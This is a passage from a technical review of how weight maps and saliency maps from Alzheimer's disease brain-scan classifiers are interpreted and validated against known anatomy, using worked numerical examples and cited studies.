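Without a penalty, the left weight in the first sample is (−0.60 + 0.98 × 0.58)/(1 − 0.98²) = −0.80. The numerator and denominator are both close to zero, so a small change in the correlations can reverse the sign. With the L1 penalty, the left volume alone gets a weight of −(0.60 − 0.10) = −0.50. The right volume's remaining correlation with the error is then −0.58 + 0.98 × 0.50 = −0.09. Its magnitude is less than the penalty of 0.1 per unit of weight, so the right weight stays at exactly zero. The L2 penalty is higher for one large weight than for two small ones, so the model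 splits the weight between the two sides.

All six models' scores have a correlation of 0.59 or 0.60 with the diagnosis. Yet the first map suggests that patients have a larger hippocampus on one side, the second suggests that only one hippocampus matters, and the third suggests that both matter about equally.

With whole scans, L1 and L2 penalties distort the map differently. Gómez-Verdejo, Parrado-Hernández and Tohka (2019), in *Sign-Consistency Based Variable Importance for Machine Learning in Brain Imaging*, note that an L1 penalty usually keeps about as many voxels as there are people in the training data. A disease tends to affect clusters of correlated voxels, and the L1 penalty removes most of the voxels in each cluster. The L2 penalty keeps them all but divides the weight among them. If the 400 or so voxels of one hippocampus were identical, each would get about 1/400 of the weight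 that one of them would get alone. An isolated voxel elsewhere could then look brighter on the map even if it contributed much less to the prediction than the hippocampus as a whole.

### Smooth and blocky penalties

Other penalties take the position of each voxel into account. A smoothness penalty adds up the squared differences between neighbouring weights, Σ(wᵢ − wⱼ)². Suppose the weights fall from 3 in the hippocampus to 0 in the tissue beside it. The penalty is 3² = 9 if the drop happens between two adjacent voxels, but only 1² + 1² + 1² = 3 if it happens in three steps of 1. This favours gradual slopes, so some of the colour spreads over the border of the hippocampus even if the tissue there contains no information.

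A total variation penalty adds up the absolute differences, Σ|wᵢ − wⱼ|. The sudden drop and the gradual one now both add 3 to the penalty, so it no longer penalizes sharp edges more. It tends to produce flat patches with clear borders, which can look like anatomical structures but would appear even if the true weights varied gradually.

These assumptions can help when they are roughly right. *Small-sample Brain Mapping* (2012) tested a method that groups correlated features into clusters, applies an L1 penalty to the clusters and repeats this with randomly varied clusters. In simulations, it outperformed the alternatives over a wide range of settings with clusters of eight or more features. But with large clusters and heavy smoothing, testing each feature separately worked best, because the features had become too similar for the sparse models to distinguish. Heavily blurred brain scans may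 well fall into that range.

### Regression with a whole scan as the predictor

Statisticians study the same problem as scalar-on-image regression, which predicts a single number, such as a test score, from an entire image:

y = α + x·β + ε

Here x is the image, α a constant, ε the error and β the coefficient image, with one coefficient per pixel. Researchers want to estimate β itself, whereas a classifier's weights are mainly used to make predictions. There are more unknown coefficients than people in the data, so researchers have to assume something about what β looks like.

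Happ, Greven and Schmid (2017), in *The Impact of Model Assumptions in Scalar-on-Image Regression*, compared eight models with different assumptions. They used ADNI brain scans of 754 people. The scans measured glucose uptake, which falls where brain tissue is failing. The models predicted scores on a cognitive test from age, gender, education and a 64 × 64-pixel part of each scan. One model failed with its standard settings, and the team added a second version with much stronger assumptions. All the others predicted about equally well, leaving roughly 60% of the variation in the scores unexplained, but their coefficient images looked different.

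| Assumption about the coefficient image | Appearance of the estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Smooth, built from spline curves | Large, round areas |
| Smooth from each pixel to the next | Similar areas with more fine detail |
| A few wavelets (small, localised wave shapes) suffice | Spiky, with abrupt changes of sign |
| A few components of the scans' own variation suffice | Rectangular streaks |

The streaks came from the way the software calculated the components. The statistically significant pixels also differed between models, and one model that predicted as well as the rest had none.

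In most models, worse cognition went with lower glucose uptake in the cingulate gyrus, which fits earlier findings in Alzheimer's disease. But in most models it also went with higher uptake near the primary motor cortex, which Happ and colleagues found harder to interpret. Suppression is one possible explanation. The disease affects the motor cortex late, so a model could use uptake there as a reference for a person's general level of uptake, much as a classifier can use head size.

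Agreement between models is only limited evidence that their coefficient maps are right. Happ and colleagues also simulated test scores by applying their own coefficient images to the real scans. In one of these images, only two small spots affected the score. Every usable model predicted the scores well when there was little noise, but none recovered the spots much better than a uniform image would have. The models' estimated images correlated fairly strongly with one another but only moderately with the true image. This design was the hardest of the four and the most similar to a disease confined to a structure as small as the hippocampus.

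Happ and colleagues measured prediction error on the same people they used to fit the models, so the models might differ more on new scans. To interpret real maps, they recommend a similar simulation in which researchers design a coefficient image that would answer their research question, generate outcomes from it with the real scans, and check whether the model can recover the image.

### Maps from patients

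Li, Oishi and colleagues (2014), in *An Efficient Approach for Differentiating Alzheimer's Disease from Normal Elderly*, trained linear SVMs on ADNI scans of 80 people with Alzheimer's disease, 141 with mild cognitive impairment and 142 healthy controls. The scans came from 51 centres whose scanners produced different brightness levels. To get around this, the team recorded which of each pixel's eight neighbours were brighter and encoded the eight results as a number from 0 to 255. They kept only voxels that differed between the groups at p < 0.001 in the training data. In ten-fold cross-validation, which trains on nine tenths of the people and tests on the remaining tenth, repeating until everyone has been tested, the method classified 83% of patients and controls correctly. For mild cognitive impairment, accuracy was only 62%, compared with 50% for guessing.

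The hippocampus and amygdala had high weights, as expected. So did the putamen and thalamus, which lie near the ventricles, along with the insula, the precuneus, parts of the cingulate gyrus and temporal lobe, and the area around the ventricles. Li and colleagues think that enlarged ventricles may explain the high weights in the putamen and thalamus. They had only shifted, rotated, scaled and sheared the brains to align them, without warping each structure onto the template. When tissue shrinks, it can pull neighbouring structures out of position, so a voxel labelled "putamen" may contain something else in a patient. The map would then highlight places where the scans differ, whether or not tissue was lost there.

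The map also doesn't show the direction of the weights, because Li and colleagues rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. Even the original weights would not mean "less tissue", because they apply to a code for brighter and darker neighbours. The maps for Alzheimer's disease and mild cognitive impairment looked similar although one classifier was far more accurate than the other, so a familiar-looking map does not guarantee a good classifier.

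*Application of Generalized Split Linearized Bregman Iteration algorithm for Alzheimer's disease prediction* (Zheng, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes a sparse model applied to scans from 57 patients and 47 controls in Beijing. The team reduced each scan to 2,527 grey-matter voxels, 8 mm on a side, so one hippocampus fills only six or seven. Cross-validated accuracy was 90.4%. They then ranked the voxels by weight and repeated the classification with the top one, the top two and so on. Accuracy rose until the top 163 voxels were included, about 6% of the total, then stayed flat.

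The flat part of the curve shows only that the other voxels add nothing once the model has those 163. The other voxels may contain much of the same information, and a different set might have done just as well, so the curve doesn't show that the disease is located in those 163. In the toy example with the L1 penalty, accuracy would also stop rising once the model had one hippocampus.

The left precentral gyrus, part of the motor cortex, had the most weight, with 13.3% of the total. The right hippocampus ranked tenth with 2.6%, and the left hippocampus ranked twenty-third with 1.5%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the weight on the motor cortex may reflect subtle movement problems in the patients. However, the right precentral gyrus had only 2.2%, about a sixth as much as the left. Sparse models can produce this kind of imbalance by choosing between two similar regions, so the sparsity penalty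 may partly explain why the left precentral gyrus ranked first.

The size of the hippocampus also affects its rank. The paper describes the percentages as sums over each region, which favours large regions. Dividing each percentage by the region's published volume moves the right hippocampus from tenth place to third, behind the left olfactory cortex and the left precentral gyrus.

There is a further reason not to treat this ranking as a map of damage. Aligning the scans and separating the tissue types can make grey matter look larger than it is, an error that Zheng and colleagues call procedural bias. It can help prediction if it affects patients and controls differently, and their model deliberately uses it. The model has two linked sets of coefficients, β and γ, and minimises

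prediction error + ‖Dβ − γ‖²/(2ν)

The matrix D encodes the expected structure of the map. Training keeps γ sparse and β close to γ, and ν controls how far β can differ from γ. Because of this difference, β can reflect procedural bias as well as lesions. Zheng and colleagues ranked the voxels by β, so a voxel can rank high because of a lesion or procedural bias.

They also tested the model on ADNI scans, where it reached 86% accuracy, and reported that the important regions were highly consistent across the two data sets. The accuracy is good evidence that the model generalises. But a linear model has the same weights whichever scans it is tested on, so the consistency is not good evidence about the map. A stronger test would be to train a separate model on each data set and compare the weights.

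Aksman, Lythgoe and colleagues (2016), in *Making use of longitudinal information in pattern recognition*, compared coefficient maps with activation patterns and group-difference maps. Their first data set contained 24 people with mild cognitive impairment and 23 controls from a German population study, each scanned twice about two and a half years apart. They measured how much each of the 356,365 voxels had to expand or contract to fit a common template. A linear SVM trained on the second scans alone reached a balanced accuracy of 53%, no better than chance. They then used both scans to find the main directions in which brains changed over time, and kept only the part of each second scan that lay along those directions. This raised accuracy to 74%. In a second data set, with 24 people who had very mild dementia and 25 controls, accuracy rose from 59% to 69%.

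In both data sets, the activation patterns matched the group-difference maps well, while the coefficient maps differed greatly from both other kinds of map. Aksman and colleagues compared the maps by eye and did not calculate their similarity, but the theory predicts this result.

The correspondence also held for the classifiers trained on the unprocessed second scans, including the one that performed at chance. With so many voxels and so few people, an SVM can fit its training scans almost perfectly and score nearly every patient +1 and every control −1. A voxel's covariance with these scores is almost the same as its covariance with the diagnosis, which is the group difference. An activation pattern from training scans can therefore look anatomically sensible even if the classifier has learned nothing that applies to new people.

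### Display thresholds

A map that colours every voxel with a non-zero weight is hard to read, so researchers usually hide the smaller weights. Iwabuchi, Liddle and Palaniyappan (2013), in *Clinical Utility of Machine-Learning Approaches in Schizophrenia*, trained SVMs on scans of 19 patients with schizophrenia and 20 controls. Following an earlier study, they showed only weights above 30% of the largest positive or negative weight. They warned against ever drawing local conclusions from the weights, because the classifier uses the pattern as a whole, but a map with only a few coloured spots can lead readers to do so.

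With a relative threshold, whether a region appears on the map depends on the most extreme weight anywhere in the brain. Suppose the largest weight is 1.0 and the hippocampal voxels have weights of 0.28. At a threshold of 30% of the maximum, the hippocampus doesn't appear. If the largest weight were 0.9, the cut-off would fall to 0.27 and the whole hippocampus would appear, although its own weights hadn't changed. In the L2 example, a threshold of 90% of the maximum would show only the left hippocampus in the first sample, and a threshold of 80% would show both.

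### Testing whether a weight is reliable

Researchers can set a threshold by estimating how large a weight would be by chance, instead of choosing one by convention. In a permutation test, they shuffle the diagnoses among the scans, retrain the model and repeat this many times. *Permutation tests for classification* (2003) applied this method to classifiers of medical scans as a whole. For a coefficient map, researchers record each voxel's weight after every retraining and check whether the real weight lies outside the usual range of these weights.

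Retraining thousands of times is slow. Gaonkar and Davatzikos (2013), in *Analytic estimation of statistical significance maps for support vector machine*, showed that a formula can approximate the result for SVMs. When voxels greatly outnumber people, nearly every scan ends up on the edge of the margin, and the weight of voxel j becomes a simple sum over the N people:

wⱼ = Bⱼ₁y₁ + Bⱼ₂y₂ + … + BⱼNyN

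Each y is a person's label, +1 or −1, and the numbers B depend only on the scans, so shuffling the labels does not change B. If the two groups are the same size, wⱼ has a mean of about zero across shuffles and a variance of about Bⱼ₁² + … + BⱼN². With many people in the study, its distribution is close to Gaussian. The p-value can be calculated from this distribution without retraining the SVM. A later variant tests each weight's contribution to the SVM's margin instead.

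A map might also depend on who happened to take part, which resampling can help check. Gómez-Verdejo and colleagues trained 10,000 SVMs, each on a random half of the people, and counted how often each voxel's weight was positive. If p is that fraction, the voxel's importance is 2|p − 0.5|, which is 0 for an even split and 1 if the sign never changes. Their significance test accounts for the fact that the 10,000 results are not independent, because the halves overlap. At the 0.05 level, a voxel passes only if its weight has the same sign in about 95% of the SVMs. A stricter version repeats the procedure after adding a few test scans with random labels and keeps each voxel's lowest score.

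They compared these methods on ADNI scans of 404 people with mild cognitive impairment and 231 controls. In each of 100 repetitions, they drew two separate samples of 100 people per group, trained on one and tested on the other, then swapped them. Every method used the same 29,852 voxels and the same threshold of 0.05.

| Method | Accuracy | Selected voxels (mean ± standard deviation) |
| --- | --- | --- |
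| Sign consistency | 76.6% | 4,420 ± 420 |
| Sign consistency, stricter version | 76.9% | 2,067 ± 255 |
| Permutation test of the weights (formula) | 71.3% | 1,884 ± 2,286 |
| Permutation test of the margin contribution (formula) | 74.5% | 14,686 ± 8,838 |
| Separate t-test for each voxel | 70.4% | 10,253 ± 2,278 |

The map coloured 6% or 49% of the voxels, depending on the method. All the methods marked the hippocampus and amygdala, which is reassuring, but a map that covers half the voxels would very likely include them anyway. The number of voxels that passed the permutation tests also varied greatly from sample to sample. A threshold of 0.05 is lenient for so many tests, since about 1,500 of the 29,852 voxels would pass by chance if none were related to the diagnosis.

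A voxel that fails such a test may still have changed. Gómez-Verdejo and colleagues also simulated scans in which six regions, including both hippocampi, differed between patients and controls. The permutation test of the weights found only 8% of the voxels in these regions, and even sign consistency found just 37%. The model divides weight among correlated voxels, which probably leaves many of them with too little to be detected.

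Another line of research aims to limit false detections over the whole map. It starts from the lasso, a linear regression with an L1 penalty that shrinks the coefficients towards zero, so ordinary p-values do not apply. A desparsified lasso corrects for the shrinkage. The corrected coefficients approximately follow a Gaussian distribution if few true coefficients differ from zero and the features do not correlate too strongly. Neighbouring voxels do correlate too strongly, so *Statistical Inference with Ensemble of Clustered Desparsified Lasso* (2018) combined the correction with clustering and averaged over many different clusterings. Chevalier, Salmon and Gramfort (2020), in *Statistical control for spatio-temporal MEG/EEG source imaging with desparsified multi-task Lasso*, adapted this approach to locate the sources of brain signals measured outside the head. Merging neighbours into clusters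 makes the test possible but reduces precision, because a significant cluster does not show which of its voxels matters.

### Why a suppressor can pass

None of these tests checks whether a region differs between patients and controls. The permutation test checks whether a weight is larger than expected if the scans were unrelated to the diagnosis. Once any part of the scan is informative, a suppressor also gets a consistently large weight.

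The two-channel example from the previous section, in which channel 2 only cancels noise, shows how strong the effect can be. With the groups coded as +1 and −1, least squares gives weights of (0.56, 1.12). With 100 people and shuffled labels, the weight of channel 2 would scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.29. The real weight is 3.9 standard deviations from zero, and roughly one shuffle in 10,000 would produce a weight that far away. With 400 people, it would be almost eight standard deviations away, so collecting more data makes the suppressor more significant.

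Resampling does not help, because the weight of channel 2 would be positive in practically every half of the sample. Strict control of false detections does not help either. The desparsified lasso tests whether a coefficient is zero when the model also contains all the other features, and the true coefficient of channel 2 is 1.12, so marking it counts as a correct detection. Scalar-on-image regression has the same problem, because even a perfect estimate of β would include the suppressors.

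Some methods change the training to make the weights easier to interpret. *Generative discriminative models for multivariate inference* (2018) adds a generative term, which pulls the weights towards describing the scans as well as separating the groups, and provides a formula for the p-values. Before training, one can also exclude voxels that don't differ between the groups, as Li and colleagues did. That removes pure suppressors, but a remaining voxel can still get a weight with the wrong sign, as the slightly shrunken amygdala did in the earlier example.

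The simplest check is to compare the coefficient map with a map of group differences. In the ADNI comparison, sign consistency marked a cluster of highly important voxels in the middle frontal gyrus that the t-tests did not. The significance of their weights doesn't show whether these voxels are suppressors or differ between the groups by too little for a t-test to detect with 200 people.

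## Neural network saliency maps compared with known anatomy

A coefficient map shows the numbers that a linear model uses, whereas different saliency methods can give different maps for the same network and scan. Most researchers have decided whether to believe a saliency map by comparing it with what they already knew about the brains of Alzheimer's patients.

*Interpretable machine learning for dementia* (Martin, Townend and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 92 studies from before March 2022 in which researchers trained a model to detect dementia and tried to explain its output. Of these, 67 used ADNI data. The hippocampus was among the most informative regions in 43 of 76 imaging studies. In 41 of 58 imaging studies, the researchers judged their maps by comparing them qualitatively with earlier anatomical findings. Seven studies included statistical tests, and four included a second classifier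 trained on only the highlighted regions. Three used simulated data, in which the researchers had chosen the regions that separated the groups.

In a qualitative comparison, researchers name the brightest regions on the map and cite papers that reported damage there. This procedure does not define in advance what would count as a mismatch. Martin and colleagues noted that most studies could not assess highlighted regions with no known link to dementia, and warned that a region important to a model is not necessarily biologically significant. A few groups also quantified the agreement.

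### Relevance and hippocampal volume

Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*, trained a network on ADNI scans of Alzheimer's patients and healthy controls. It classified 88% of the test scans correctly. They made the maps with LRP, which calls each voxel's share of the output score its relevance. Working backwards, a unit j with relevance Rⱼ passes on to each unit i that feeds it

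Rᵢ→ⱼ = ((1 + β) · z⁺ᵢⱼ/z⁺ⱼ − β · z⁻ᵢⱼ/z⁻ⱼ) · Rⱼ

where z⁺ᵢⱼ and z⁻ᵢⱼ are the positive and negative inputs from i to j, and z⁺ⱼ and z⁻ⱼ are their totals. Suppose a unit with a relevance of 1 receives inputs of +3, +1 and −2. With β = 0, the three sources get 0.75, 0.25 and 0. With β = 1, they get 1.5, 0.5 and −1. The shares add up to 1 either way, so the relevance of the whole map adds up to the network's score.

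To show how much the maps varied, Böhle and colleagues picked the two patients whose maps differed most among those the network had classified as having Alzheimer's disease with a score above 90%. In one patient, the relevance lay mainly in the hippocampus, entorhinal cortex, amygdala and other parts of the temporal lobe. In the other, it lay mainly in the frontal lobe and the superior temporal gyrus. The researchers suggested that such differences might reflect stages or subtypes of the disease, which is possible because the disease largely spares the hippocampus in some patients. But they did not check whether the second patient had lost frontal tissue, so the frontal relevance could reflect either that patient's pattern of disease or an error in the map.

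Among correctly classified patients, LRP gave a correlation of −0.56 between hippocampal relevance and hippocampal volume, so smaller hippocampi tended to get more relevance. The correlation weakened to −0.36 at β = 1. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals during the backward pass, gave a nonsignificant correlation of 0.10 for the same network. Böhle and colleagues had already argued for a β near zero on other grounds, and took the stronger correlation at low β as further support. This is a reasonable way to choose a method, but it makes the fit with anatomy partly a result of that choice.

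The regional ranking matches the known anatomy of Alzheimer's disease only loosely. The areas with the largest increase in relevance relative to healthy controls included the transverse temporal gyrus, the hippocampus, the planum temporale and the amygdala. Böhle and colleagues pointed out that these are all in the temporal lobe, where one would expect Alzheimer's damage. However, the transverse temporal gyrus contains the primary auditory cortex, and tangles reach the primary sensory areas last.

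Dyrba, Hanzig and colleagues (2021), in *Improving 3D convolutional neural network comprehensibility via interactive visualization of relevance maps*, repeated the volume comparison on a larger scale. They trained a network on 663 ADNI participants and tested it on 1,655 people from a later phase of ADNI, the Australian AIBL study and the German DELCODE study. Before training, they removed the estimated effects of age, sex, head size and scanner field strength from every voxel. In the DELCODE sample, the correlation between hippocampal relevance and volume was −0.87.

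Part of this correlation would arise even if the map put the relevance in the wrong places. Suppose LRP always assigned 5% of the total relevance to the hippocampus, regardless of what the network had used. People with small hippocampi tend to get higher scores and therefore more relevance overall, so their hippocampal relevance would be higher too. Dyrba and colleagues reported that relevance summed over the whole brain had a correlation of −0.62 with hippocampal volume. A map with fixed shares would have the same correlation, which corresponds to 38% of variance explained, compared with 76% for the real maps. The location of the relevance therefore carried information, but much less than −0.87 suggests on its own. The LRP formula also includes each voxel's own value, so relevance and volume are not independent measurements.

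The result also depended on the training run. Dyrba and colleagues trained ten more networks, each on about nine tenths of the same ADNI scans. The correlation ranged from −0.88 to −0.44 across these networks, although they distinguished dementia patients from controls about equally well.

### A sliding cube of tissue loss

Correlations cannot show whether the network's output depends on the hippocampus, so Dyrba and colleagues tested this by altering a scan. They chose a healthy participant from the German study whose hippocampus was exactly the expected size. The network gave this person a 20% probability of disease. They then moved a cube with 30 mm edges across the brain, halving the grey-matter values inside it and recording the new probability at each position.

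The probability rose most in the areas that were bright on the average LRP maps. This is better evidence that the network used those areas, because the test does not rely on LRP. The test is coarse, however. The cube has a volume of 27 cubic centimetres, about eight times that of a hippocampus, so any cube that covers the hippocampus also covers much of the surrounding tissue. The total relevance in the scan rose most when the edge of the cube just touched an important region. Dyrba and colleagues concluded that the network probably responds more to thinning than to an even loss of volume. The cube's sharp edges, which real atrophy does not have, may have contributed to this rise. The researchers called the findings preliminary because the computation was so slow that they had tested only one person.

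In their most informative comparison, which did not involve maps, they also classified people by hippocampal volume alone and compared the results using the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient scores higher than a randomly chosen control, so 0.5 is chance.

| Test sample | Dementia: volume alone | Dementia: network | Mild impairment: volume alone | Mild impairment: network |
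| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Later ADNI phase | 0.917 | 0.913 | 0.683 | 0.684 |
| AIBL | 0.927 | 0.950 | 0.741 | 0.763 |
| DELCODE | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.774 | 0.775 |

The network, with about 700,000 parameters, did barely better than a single measurement. This would be expected if it had mostly learned to measure the hippocampus, but equally if it had learned to measure something that shrinks or widens as the hippocampus shrinks, such as the amygdala or the temporal horn.

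### Maps compared with meta-analyses

Saliency maps can be compared across the whole brain with a meta-analysis of group-difference maps. Wang, Honnorat and colleagues (2022), in *Deep neural network heatmaps capture Alzheimer's disease patterns*, combined 77 studies of 3,817 participants. The studies had reported 773 places where patients had less grey matter. The meta-analysis software turns each place into a blurred spot and marks the areas where spots from different studies overlap more than expected by chance.

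They then trained networks on 502 ADNI scans, kept the most accurate design (87%) and made average saliency maps with LRP, integrated gradients and guided Grad-CAM. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over copies of the scan at different brightness levels. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the coarse Grad-CAM map by a finer one from guided backpropagation. A fourth map showed the weights of a linear SVM, which was 81% accurate.

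Wang and colleagues measured the agreement between two maps with the Dice score, which is twice the overlapping volume divided by the sum of the two volumes. If two maps are the same size and share half their voxels, the score is 0.5. They smoothed each map to 16 different degrees, kept an unsmoothed version, applied 50 thresholds to each of the 17 versions, and reported the highest of the 850 scores.

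| Map | Best Dice score with the meta-analysis | Best Dice score with an artificial hippocampal signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| LRP | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| SVM weights | 0.48 | 0.74 |

The right-hand column comes from a separate test, in which Wang and colleagues brightened the hippocampus in half of 10,000 artificial scans and trained new models to detect the change. The hippocampus was the only difference between the groups, so a faithful map had to highlight it, and all four maps did so fairly well. Real scans are harder because the disease changes many regions at once and a network can use only some of them.

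The meta-analysis map, which Wang and colleagues call the ground truth, shows where patients differ from controls on average. A network could reach 87% using only a few of those regions, and a perfectly faithful map of that network would then get a low Dice score. A faithful map of the SVM could also score low, because the SVM's weights can include suppressors. Choosing the best of 850 versions also raises every score. Smoothing alone raised scores by as much as 0.19 for integrated gradients and by more than 0.3 for the SVM weights. Wang and colleagues justified the search by pointing out that nobody knows how much smoothing the meta-analysis map contains. That is fair, but the search makes the ranking of the methods more trustworthy than the scores.

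A Dice score of 0.55 is also hard to judge without knowing what a meaningless map would score. Leonardsen, Persson and colleagues (2024) included such maps for comparison in *Constructing personalized characterizations of structural brain aberrations in patients with dementia*. They trained networks on 854 people with various dementia diagnoses, mostly probable Alzheimer's disease, and 854 matched controls. The networks distinguished patients from controls with an AUC of 0.91. They averaged the LRP maps of the 697 patients the networks classified correctly, and compared the average with a meta-analysis of 124 articles. The comparison maps came from a network that distinguished men from women, an untrained network with random weights, and the dementia network applied to scrambled scans.

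They also tested whether the highlighted areas affected the dementia network's output. They replaced a small cube around the brightest voxel with random noise, recorded the new output, and repeated this for the next brightest area, 20 times in all.

| Source of the map | Correlation with the meta-analysis | Average fall in predicted probability after masking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dementia network | 0.64 | 0.231 |
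| Network for sex | 0.41 | 0.009 |
| Untrained network | 0.40 | 0.002 |
| Dementia network, scrambled scans | 0.12 | −0.001 |

The untrained network had learned nothing about dementia, yet its map had a correlation of 0.40 with the known anatomy of the disease. Leonardsen and colleagues had expected this map to follow the brightness of the scan, and so to reflect general brain structure. Much of the agreement between a saliency map and the literature may therefore come from the anatomy that all brains share. The difference between 0.40 and the trained network's 0.64 is a better measure of what training contributed than 0.64 alone.

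Masking distinguished the maps far more clearly than the anatomical comparison did. Hiding the areas that mattered to the sex network hardly changed the dementia score, although that network's map also resembled the meta-analysis. Leonardsen and colleagues cautioned that this test is partly circular, because areas that matter to a model will affect its output. This circularity is a problem when the test is used to show that the areas are diseased. The test can still help show whether the model uses them, because hiding the areas highlighted by a faithful map should change the model's output.

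### The missing hippocampus

The brightest regions on Leonardsen and colleagues' average map were the nucleus accumbens, the amygdala and the parahippocampal gyrus. The researchers called the absence of the hippocampus from this list surprising. They thought the disease might have been elsewhere in these patients, but considered the method a more likely cause. The network's filters cover areas larger than the region of interest, and LRP spreads the relevance back over everything the filters cover. They also suspected that the network detects atrophy from gaps around a structure, in which case the relevance would fall beside the hippocampus.

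This explanation is plausible, but if LRP can move relevance from the hippocampus to its surroundings, it can also do the reverse. A bright hippocampus on another study's map could then mean that the network measured the temporal horn instead.

Leonardsen and colleagues also reported that when the network misclassified a patient as healthy, the map looked just like that of a correctly classified healthy person, so a doctor could not have noticed the error from the map.

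### Forecasting dementia

Predicting an outcome that was not part of the training is a harder test than matching the literature. Leonardsen and colleagues applied their networks to 1,138 ADNI participants with mild cognitive impairment whose scans they had not used for training. Of these participants, 304 developed dementia during follow-up. They reduced each saliency map to 64 numbers that captured its main patterns, and used these to try to predict who would have dementia up to five years later.

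| Information used | AUC at five years | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age and sex | 0.515 | 51.1% |
| Age, sex and the network's score | 0.889 | 83.6% |
| Age, sex, score and saliency map | 0.903 | 84.1% |

The network's score accounted for nearly all of the predictive performance. This is good evidence that the network had learned something about the brain that matters for the course of the illness, and not just a quirk of the labels. Adding the saliency map raised the AUC by 0.014 (p = 0.035), and Leonardsen and colleagues described as modest the evidence that maps are informative beyond the score.

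Even a larger gain would not have shown that the maps were faithful to how the network arrived at its score. A saliency map is computed from the scan and retains some of its structure, so even an unfaithful map can contain predictive information that the score leaves out. The map of an untrained network might also improve the forecast. A fairer comparison would add 64 numbers taken directly from the scan and test whether the saliency map still improved the forecast.

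### Two scores from 2024

Two related groups proposed scores for ranking models by how well their saliency maps match the disease. The groups disagree about what a correct map is.

*Quantitative Evaluation of the Saliency Map for Alzheimer's Disease Classifier* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares saliency maps with the volume loss in each patient's own brain. It divides the brain into 95 regions and, for each patient, correlates the saliency of each region, adjusted for its size, with the volume that region lost between the first and last visit. The brain volume change score is this correlation averaged over all patients, so a high score means that the maps tend to be brightest where each patient's brain shrank most.

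An ordinary network scored 0.32 on ADNI scans. Zhang and colleagues raised the score to 0.51 by adding training scans with small changes designed to mislead the network, and to 0.60 by also hiding blocks of the scan during training, often the blocks with the largest gradients. Accuracy also rose from 86% to 90%.

The score depends on both how much of the damage the network uses and how faithfully the map shows what the network uses. For example, if four regions lost 5, 4, 3 and 0 units of volume and a network used only the first, a faithful map would have saliencies of 1, 0, 0 and 0, and its correlation with the losses would be 0.62. A map that copied the losses would score 1, even though it would misrepresent what the network used. Hiding the most important blocks during training makes a network use more of the brain, so the rise to 0.60 may reflect a change in what the network used, with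 no improvement in the maps' faithfulness. A fixed map of the regions that shrink in most patients could also score well. Comparing each patient's map with another patient's losses would show how much of the score is specific to the individual.

In *A Quantitative Approach for Evaluating Disease Focus and Interpretability*, Tam, Liang and colleagues (2024) scored saliency maps against published findings on Alzheimer's disease. Their disease-focus score is the average of the points given to the ten regions with the highest median saliency. A region gets 2 points if it is among the areas most affected by the disease, such as the hippocampus, entorhinal cortex, amygdala and enlarged ventricles, 1 point if studies have found lesser changes there, and 0 otherwise.

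A network trained from scratch scored 1.75, and one first trained on other kinds of medical images scored 1.9. Moving one region down a category lowers the score by 0.1, so the difference amounts to one or two regions. The categories are also generous. The precentral gyrus, in the motor cortex, gets one point, and the published scores can only be reproduced if the middle and inferior temporal gyri get full marks, although they lie outside the medial temporal lobe. No region in any network's top ten got 0.

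The score also misses obvious faults. The pretrained network's saliency maps were bright in the empty background outside the head, which Tam and colleagues attributed to its earlier training. Further training with rotated, cropped and otherwise altered scans fixed this, but the score stayed at 1.9 because the background is not one of the regions it covers. The pretrained networks also had almost the same top ten regions for correctly classified patients as for correctly classified healthy people. Such a ranking therefore cannot show that a particular person has disease in those regions, though it may show which regions a network uses to detect disease.

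### What doctors made of the maps

In *An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment*, Singh, Brima and colleagues (2025) asked four radiologists and two neurologists to judge explanations of a network's output. The network distinguished healthy people from those with Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment and from those with frontotemporal dementia. In interviews of an hour or more, the doctors saw a sample case with several kinds of explanation.

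The radiologists found saliency maps of limited use because they have to describe findings region by region, which a coloured overlay does not do. They preferred short written summaries of the abnormal regions. The neurologists liked group-level explanations, which place a patient among people who tend to remain stable or to decline. They saw some value in showing how similar patients had fared, but worried that this could frighten people. Six doctors are a small sample, and Singh and colleagues acknowledged that the neurologists may already have favoured such tools.

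The interviews were about usefulness, and an explanation can be useful to a doctor without being faithful to the network. For example, the software's written summaries mention a region only if its relevance, volume and cortical thickness are all abnormal. If the network relied heavily on a region of normal size, perhaps as a suppressor, the summary would leave it out. Doctors would see only the parts of the network's reasoning that agreed with ordinary brain measurements.

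### How much agreement is worth

The anatomical evidence is worth taking seriously. Integrated gradients, guided Grad-CAM and LRP work differently, yet all three highlighted both hippocampi in Wang and colleagues' study. Dyrba and colleagues' average maps looked alike in ADNI and in German patients, and the sliding cube method, which doesn't use LRP, highlighted the same areas. Leonardsen and colleagues' maps matched the literature better than any of their control maps, and their network predicted diagnoses years in advance. Together, these results would be very unlikely if the networks had learned only scanner quirks or if the maps were pure noise.

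But these pieces of evidence are less independent than they look. The three methods were applied to the same networks and scans, so they could share errors. The ADNI and German maps also came from the same network. The forecasts depended mostly on the score, which can be right for reasons the map does not show.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a certain mapping method is faithful. Suppose also that 90% of Alzheimer's networks really use the hippocampus, so that a faithful map highlights it 90% of the time. The weight of the evidence depends on how often an unfaithful map would highlight it too. By Bayes' rule,

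odds after seeing the map = odds before × P(highlighted | faithful) / P(highlighted | unfaithful)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio.

| Invented scenario | Highlighted if faithful | Highlighted if unfaithful | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the map is faithful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfaithful maps rarely highlight the hippocampus | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 | 90% |
| Unfaithful maps often highlight it | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 60% |
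| As above, but researchers try up to three settings and publish the first map that highlights it | 0.999 | 0.936 | 1.07 | 52% |

In the third scenario, an unfaithful method fails only if all three attempts miss the hippocampus, which has a probability of 0.4³ = 0.064 if the attempts are independent. Almost every published map then highlights the hippocampus, whether or not the map is faithful, so readers learn almost nothing from that highlight.

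In the middle scenario, a second method that agrees with the first raises the chance from 60% to 69%, but only if the two methods' errors are independent. If they make the same errors, the chance stays at 60%.

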